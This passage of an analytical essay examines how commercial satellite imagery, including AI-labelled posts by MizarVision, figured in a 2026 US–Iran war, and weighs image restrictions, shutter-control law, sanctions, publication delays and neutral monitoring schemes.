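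The public images mainly exposed the stronger side, which already knew far more about its enemy from secret intelligence. The United States and Israel knew where Iran's leaders would be on a particular morning, and Iran had no comparable intelligence. The images may have slightly narrowed this gap in knowledge, but that didn't necessarily make the crisis safer.

A war between opponents as unequal as the United States and Iran can reveal little about what the same posts would do between India and Pakistan. Under Fearon's condition for peace, a deal that both sides would keep exists only if the advantage of striking first is smaller than the combined damage from war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States would win 95% of wars that it started and 90% of wars that Iran started, and that war would do each side damage worth a tenth of what was at stake. The first-strike advantage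 is 5 points and the combined damage is 20, so a deal exists. If pictures help Iran aim and the 90% falls to 85%, the advantage doubles to 10 points, but a deal still exists. Between two more equal states with an advantage of 18 points, the same 5-point increase would raise it to 23 and leave no deal that both would keep.

The posts also warned the Americans. After the 24 February post, the commander at Prince Sultan could have moved the Patriot launchers. A private image from TEE-01B gave no such warning. Asked about adversaries who shared intelligence with Iran, Hegseth said that "ultimately we move things around", and commanders did move most personnel at the threatened bases out of range when the war began. But tankers and radar planes were still at Prince Sultan in mid- and late March, after weeks of posts and at least one earlier strike. Large aircraft need long runways within reach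 of the fighting, so commanders may have nowhere else to put them even when they know the enemy can see them.

### Telling public images from private supply

To show that the posts affected decisions before the war, historians would need dated records of those decisions. Good evidence would be an Iranian order that cited a post as it moved ships or raised the alert level, or American or Israeli minutes in which planners changed the war's start date because of the pictures. A change of plan on the day of a post would not be enough, since other things were also happening on most of those days.

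Statistics probably can't settle whether MizarVision's labels made Iranian strikes more likely during the war. Suppose that in a month Iran would strike 30% of comparable sites that MizarVision had not labelled and 40% of those it had. A researcher would need about 350 sites in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Vandermeersch cites a count of at least 20 damaged American sites in the whole war.

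Individual strikes could be more informative. If Iran hit an aircraft that had arrived after the last pass by TEE-01B and the Russian satellites, and MizarVision had posted the aircraft's position before the strike, the post would be a likely source of the targeting information. Investigators would still have to rule out the possibility that an agent had reported the position. Iranian target files would be better evidence. The leaked documents tie TEE-01B to particular places and times, and a target file containing MizarVision's labelled images would tie the company to particular targets in the same way.

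A copied mistake might be the most convincing evidence that Iran used MizarVision's posts. If MizarVision's software had labelled a row of fuel trucks as a Patriot battery, and Iran's files then listed a Patriot battery at that spot, the error would point to the post as the source, because only MizarVision would have supplied the wrong label. The image alone would not, because Chang Guang may have sold it to MizarVision and also sent it privately to Iran.

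## Attempts to restrict publication in 2026

American satellite companies began withholding images of the Gulf in early March, a month before the first reports that US intelligence thought Iran was using MizarVision's labelled images of American forces. The companies had no power over MizarVision, but they supplied many of the images that newsrooms and researchers relied on. Their restrictions are the nearest thing to a test of what happens when disclosure stops, though there were no controls and only some suppliers were covered. The restrictions also began a week into the war, so they can't show how withholding images before a war would affect whether it breaks out.

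### From a four-day delay to an indefinite hold

CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) describes how Planet, which now has more than 200 satellites, cut off its customers. On 6 March the company delayed new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days. On 11 March it extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases. Planet said it wanted to keep adversaries from using the images against allied troops and civilians. According to Payload's *Intel Authorization Act Proposes Limiting Commercial EO Access*, it also said that no government request or pressure led to the March decision.

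Shakil (2026), in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, reported on 4 April that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to withhold pictures of the conflict region indefinitely. Planet Labs agreed and withheld everything it had collected since about 8 March. It then released images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest.

Accounts differ on whether Vantor restricted imagery at the US government's request. In early March one of its executives wrote that widely available imagery makes it "much harder to obscure what is actually happening". Within days the company stopped its occasional public releases from the Gulf. A spokesperson told CJR that the US government had made no explicit request and that Vantor may tighten access during conflicts under longstanding policies. The Washington Post's *Iran has hit far more U.S.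 military assets than reported* (2026) says that both Vantor and Planet complied with government requests.

Planet reopened much of its archive in early July, after nearly four months of restrictions. Israel National News reported that the release contained roughly 250,000 high-resolution images taken from 9 March onward, and BBC News used them to study the damage to Iran's nuclear sites at Esfahan and Bushehr. But access was still only partly restored in November, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), which summarises a New York Times opinion piece by the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs.

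### Licences, requests and sanctions

Since 1992 every American company that photographs the Earth from orbit has needed a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The licence lets the government order the company to withhold images for national security reasons, a power known as shutter control. Such an order goes to a satellite operator rather than a newspaper, so it largely escapes the constitutional ban on censoring the press in advance.

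The government has never formally used this power. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. A 2020 rule change narrowed shutter control, partly because foreign satellites could collect much of the same data. Restrictions must now apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary".

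An indefinite hold on Iran and the whole Gulf would be hard to defend under that standard. A voluntary request doesn't have to meet that standard, though a company may find it almost as hard to refuse as an order. Ballinger notes that the US government is these companies' largest customer. Planet's defence and intelligence business grew by more than 50% last year.

*When Commercial Satellites Become Wartime Intelligence* (Villanueva, 2026) describes another American law, the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, which bars American companies from selling images of Israel more detailed than those foreign companies already offer. For two decades this kept American images of Israel to a resolution of about two metres. In 2020 regulators relaxed the limit to 40 centimetres because foreign images had improved. The law therefore can't hide anything a determined buyer could see elsewhere, and MizarVision was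 able to show individual F-22s at Ovda.

Washington can't license Chinese companies, so it used sanctions. On 8 May 2026 it sanctioned MizarVision; The Earth Eye, which supplied Iran's TEE-01B satellite; and Chang Guang, which operates the Jilin satellites. The U.S. Department of State's *Disrupting Iran's Overseas Military Procurement Networks* (2026) gives the legal grounds. The department accused MizarVision of publishing images and The Earth Eye of supplying them to Iran, but it listed both under the same clause, for assistance to Iran connected with arms. In this case, the American government treated publishing images openly as assistance to Iran.

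Chang Guang's record gives little reason to expect sanctions to stop such work. The company had been under American sanctions since December 2023, but according to the State Department, it still collected images of American and allied bases for Iran in 2026.

### When a published image becomes military support

Villanueva, a lawyer, proposes six factors for distinguishing ordinary publication from intelligence work for a belligerent. They help in applying existing law and do not create a new rule. The last column of the table shows how they apply to MizarVision.

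| Factor | Closer to wartime intelligence when | MizarVision's posts |
|---|---|---|
| State connection | A government owns, funds or directs the provider | Small state stake, no proof of direction |
| Type of product | The provider enhances or labels the images | Software labelled aircraft, ships and air defences |
| Tailoring | The product covers an active conflict | US forces around Iran, during the fighting |
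| Operational integration | A military uses it to choose targets | US intelligence believes Iran did |
| Exclusivity and asymmetry | One side receives it alone, or it foreseeably helps one side | Open to everyone, but mostly about one side |
| Knowledge | The provider knows of the military use, or should | Harder to deny after the press reports of April |

Villanueva gives the most weight to operational integration, which is also the factor a publisher is least able to judge, because the evidence is in a foreign army's files. A court could use the six factors years later, but they are less useful to an editor who has to decide within hours whether to post a picture of a runway. They work best in extreme cases. An image of a bombed hospital published weeks after the bombing meets almost none of them, while The Earth Eye's supply of images to Iran meets most.

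The law of neutrality doesn't clearly oblige China to stop its companies. Under the Hague rules, a neutral government need not prevent belligerents from using telegraph cables on its territory, even if private companies own them. Someone could argue that satellite images are a modern equivalent. Villanueva finds this argument less convincing when the company also interprets the images, since a cable operator only carries messages and may not know what they contain.

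Classification matters for escalation because a satellite that serves an army may become a lawful target. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a civilian object loses its protection if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Ground stations and the computers that label the images could lose protection too. Russian officials have warned that Western commercial satellites helping Ukraine could become targets, and the United States has said it would respond to attacks on American infrastructure.

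In a crisis, this gives a state that fears exposure something to attack before it attacks its rival. The state might jam a company's satellite solely to hide a defensive redeployment, but its rival would lose sight of the airfields when it most wanted to see them, and could reasonably conclude that an attack had begun. The danger would be greater if the company were from a third country, whose government would then have its own reason to respond.

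### What people could still see

Newsrooms soon found other sources of satellite data. Naharnet's *Satellite images begin to show damage wrought by Iran war* carries an Associated Press analysis of Airbus images from 15 March that showed wrecked hangars at Al Dhafra, a base in the United Arab Emirates that normally hosts about 2,000 American troops. Bellingcat mapped damage with radar data from a European science satellite. The New York Times used free images from Copernicus, the European Union's satellite programme, to show the destruction of towns in southern Lebanon.

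The substitutes were often coarser or slower. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that the blackout took away independent checks in the 24 to 72 hours after a strike, when governments' accounts are still in dispute. Planet's early images had helped journalists show that the United States had probably hit the girls' school in Minab, a finding the Pentagon at first disputed. If the 14-day delay had applied from the first day of the war, nobody could have used Planet's pictures of the school before mid-March.

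To assess damage to American bases, The Washington Post used satellite images of Iran's strikes that Iranian state-affiliated news agencies had been publishing since the war began. It compared 128 of these with Copernicus images and whatever Planet images it could get. It confirmed 109, set aside 19 because the comparison was inconclusive, and found no sign that Iran had altered any. The Post also searched Planet's images separately and found ten damaged or destroyed structures that the Iranian images had not shown.

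The reporters' final count was 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American sites by 14 April. This is a minimum for those sites, because the reporters counted only one structure when several seemed to have been hit but they had no sharp image from another source. More than half of the damage was at the naval headquarters in Bahrain and three bases in Kuwait. A US military spokesperson disputed that the damage was extensive but gave no specifics.

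The hold delayed public knowledge of the damage but did not prevent it. It also gave Iran, rather than American companies, much of the control over which pictures of American bases the American public saw. Iran had a strong incentive to publish its hits and leave out its misses. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel who reviewed the images, noted that they showed no stray craters and called the attacks precise. He may be right, but pictures that Iran selected are weak evidence of how often it missed.

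### Whether the hold protected troops

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, argued for restriction in a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth. The committee's *Airbus Space Likely Provided Satellite Imagery of US Military Assets to China* (2026) quotes him as arguing that near-real-time, annotated images of particular aircraft at a base in combat are "targeting data for enemy forces". He wanted Hegseth to press Airbus to restrict its images as Planet had, according to Fox News' *Satellite images may have tipped off Iran before US base attack*. A commander whose troops are under fire can't wait for proof that the enemy has used a particular picture, and a few days' delay does most customers little harm.

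Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, accepted that reasoning but opposed the indefinite hold. "A two-week delay solves the targeting problem," he told CJR. After two weeks, most aircraft and launchers will have moved.

The damage count mostly supports him. Structures made up 95% of what the Post counted, and because they can't move, Iran could target them using pictures from before the war. A longer hold would have protected them no better than a short one. The radar plane that Iran destroyed at Prince Sultan on 27 March is a partial exception. Satellite images show that crews had repeatedly parked it at the same spot on an unprotected taxiway, and two-week-old pictures can reveal such a habit. An indefinite hold would have kept the habit out of that company's published pictures, but crews could also have avoided the problem by varying where they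 parked the plane.

A long hold can also keep an enemy from learning whether a strike worked. If a radar is still out of action after three weeks, a delayed picture would show Iran that it did not need to fire another missile at it. Withholding the picture for longer helps against an opponent with no satellites of its own, but Iran could check its strikes with TEE-01B.

Iran hit the tankers at Prince Sultan about a week after Planet's first delay and the radar plane three weeks after it. Iran evidently did not need fresh pictures from Planet for either strike, and in May CJR found no evidence that it had used images from any American company. Whether the hold prevented other strikes is unknown, because Iran was running short of missiles, the Americans had moved most of their personnel out of range, and the restrictions covered all the Gulf bases at once, leaving no similar unrestricted base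 for comparison.

Kevin O'Connell, former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, says competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered pictures of the places that American companies had stopped showing. The effect of losing one supplier depends on how many others a user has. Suppose Planet gets a usable picture of a base on 70% of days and each of four other satellites gets one on 30%.

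| User | Chance of a picture on a given day, with Planet | Without Planet |
|---|---|---|
| A government with access to all five | 93% | 76% |
| A newsroom with Planet and one other | 79% | 30% |

These invented figures assume that the satellites succeed or fail independently, though one bank of cloud would block the view of all the optical ones. The government loses some of its coverage and the newsroom loses most of its own, roughly as one would expect from O'Connell's account.

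Restrictions could also lead a hostile government to switch to suppliers that are harder to monitor. In January 2020 General McKenzie knew which commercial images Iran was buying and timed the evacuation of Ain al-Asad accordingly. American commanders would probably find it harder to learn which images Iran ordered from a Chinese company or took with its own satellite.

Lair guessed that the real reason for the indefinite hold was embarrassment over what the images had revealed. The area it covered gives this some support. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) notes that the restrictions spread to Gaza and Lebanon, including places where no American forces are officially stationed. But Planet had said it also wanted to protect allies, and Planet and Vantor had both limited images of Gaza in 2023, long before there was any damage to American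 bases to hide.

### New plans in Washington and Europe

In July the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill that would give restrictions a firmer legal basis. It would stop imagery companies with government contracts from publishing "sensitive imagery that could harm national security" (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). The committee's summary includes no limit on area or duration. Payload interpreted the bill as ending the companies' freedom to regulate themselves. ICEYE, the Finnish radar company, asked that operators have a say in how the system works.

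By November the committee had also asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate these companies. Contracts give the government more leverage than requests, because a company that refuses could lose its biggest customer. That leverage would not extend to foreign companies that sell nothing to the U.S. government.

European governments want satellites that Washington can't switch off. *Europe's push to reduce US reliance is reshaping the defense space market* (Ruitenberg, 2026) reports that officials at a Paris conference in September cited the Middle East restrictions and the American halt in intelligence sharing with Ukraine in March 2025. Guillaume de la Brosse of the European Commission called for a minimum set of satellites under European public ownership. The consultancy Novaspace expects the number of defence surveillance satellites to more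 than quadruple by 2035.

Germany's interior ministry bought exclusive use of dedicated satellite capacity from Planet, an American company, with the data stored on European servers, according to Planet Labs' *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract* (2026). The servers would make it harder for Washington to cut off Germany's access to images it already has, but new images would still depend on Planet.

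CSIS warned that broad or lasting restrictions would drive users to other suppliers, and recommended narrow, temporary ones. If Europe's plans succeed, the next American request to withhold images will cover a smaller share of the world's imagery. That would protect journalists from a blackout, but more governments would have to agree to withhold a dangerous image for a day while diplomats talked.

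### Delays and coarser images

A publication delay that is appropriate during a war may be too long during the crisis that precedes it. Reuters' counts of aircraft at Prince Sultan Air Base show how much the public would have known by 28 February, when the bombing of Iran began, if every company had followed the rules Planet later adopted.

| Date of image | Aircraft | Public after four days | Public after 14 days |
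|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 27 | 21 February | 3 March |
| 21 February | At least 43 | 25 February | 7 March |
| 25 February | 38 | 1 March | 11 March |

A four-day delay would have let readers see the force grow before the war, but the images would have been too old to target aircraft that had since moved. A 14-day delay would have hidden the whole build-up until after the first bombs fell. A sensible rule might therefore delay images by a few days during a crisis and lengthen the delay only once fighting begins.

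Lower-resolution images are another way to show a build-up without much detail. A fighter such as the F-22 is about 19 metres long, and a large tanker aircraft is about 42.

| Resolution | Length of fighter in image | Length of tanker in image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 metres | 38 pixels | 84 pixels |
| 3 metres | 6 pixels | 14 pixels |
| 10 metres | 2 pixels | 4 pixels |

At three-metre resolution, an analyst could probably count tankers on an open apron but would struggle to tell one type of fighter from another. At ten metres, aircraft appear only as specks, but new camps and supply roads are still visible, as in the 1991 SPOT image of the Saudi desert. The public would still learn that an army was gathering. An attacker could no longer pick out the most valuable aircraft but would still know which apron was full, which may be enough for targeting.

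Low-resolution images also cause mistakes. The images of Kuwait in 1990, with a resolution of five metres, were too coarse to show whether 250,000 Iraqi troops were there. In a crisis, a government might assume the worst about a blurred object that it could have identified in a sharper image.

### Labels and equal coverage

Rules for AI labelling could reduce false alarms more easily than they could hide forces. A government could require publishers to mark machine-made labels, as the NGA does in its own reports, to state how often similar alarms have been wrong, and to have a person check any claim that an attack is near. If a general staff read that about 19 in 20 similar alarms had been wrong, it would have less reason to panic.

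Banning labels altogether would do little to hinder a well-equipped army, which can run its own detector on the raw image in minutes, but it would do more against an armed group with no analysts. The ban would bind only publishers within reach of the government that imposed it. MizarVision kept publishing from Hangzhou while American companies withheld even unlabelled images.

Existing restrictions often make coverage less equal. The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment protects Israel but not its neighbours. In May 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit the distribution of images of its territory. It had good reason to do so, since it was defending itself against an invasion, but a similar agreement before a war could leave one side's airfields visible while hiding the other side's preparations.

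Showing both sides equally often would still expose one more than the other. A state with three military airfields loses more from a complete map of its hangars than one with 30, because an attacker can hit all three at once. It would be more useful to publish the same kind of news about both sides' preparations, including reports that an airfield is quiet.

### A neutral publisher

Egypt and Israel tried something similar after their 1973 war. Under a September 1975 agreement, up to 200 American civilians ran watch stations and electronic sensors around the Giddi and Mitla passes, the main routes through the western Sinai. They reported any military movement into the passes, and any preparations they saw for it, to both countries and the United Nations force in the area. American aircraft also photographed the zone every seven to ten days, or sooner on request, and both countries received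 the results.

The United States was hardly neutral, since it armed Israel, but each side could accept a monitor that gave both the same information. Each government knew what the other had learned, while voters and newspapers did not see every picture, so Egypt and Israel got much of the reassurance of common knowledge without the public pressure. The warnings were also useful because a buffer zone separated the armies, so an attack would have taken time to arrive. The two countries signed a peace treaty in 1979, though American aid and the buffer zone probably contributed at least as much as the sensors.

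In 1978 France proposed a worldwide version, an International Satellite Monitoring Agency, at the United Nations. It would check arms agreements and watch crises. A group of UN experts reported in 1981 that the agency was feasible and could grow in stages, first interpreting images from national satellites, then building ground stations, and finally launching its own satellites. The United States and the Soviet Union opposed it, and the agency was never created.

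The first stage would be much easier now, because an agency could buy commercial satellite images and search them with existing software. It could telephone both governments before publishing, and withhold coordinates while confirming that a force had left the border. But an agency without its own satellites would depend on suppliers, which can stop providing images at short notice, as Planet did in March 2026.

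Common Space, a nonprofit, wants to launch a satellite for humanitarian workers and journalists that no government can shut off. Its co-founder Bill Greer, a former Maxar employee, told CJR that the group wants to avoid financial ties to any government. It still has to raise the money, find a country outside American control to license the satellite, and decide how to keep armies from using the images. Keeping armies from using them may be the hardest part, because Common Space would face the same choice as Planet about images of troops under fire, and no government would share the blame for a wrong decision.
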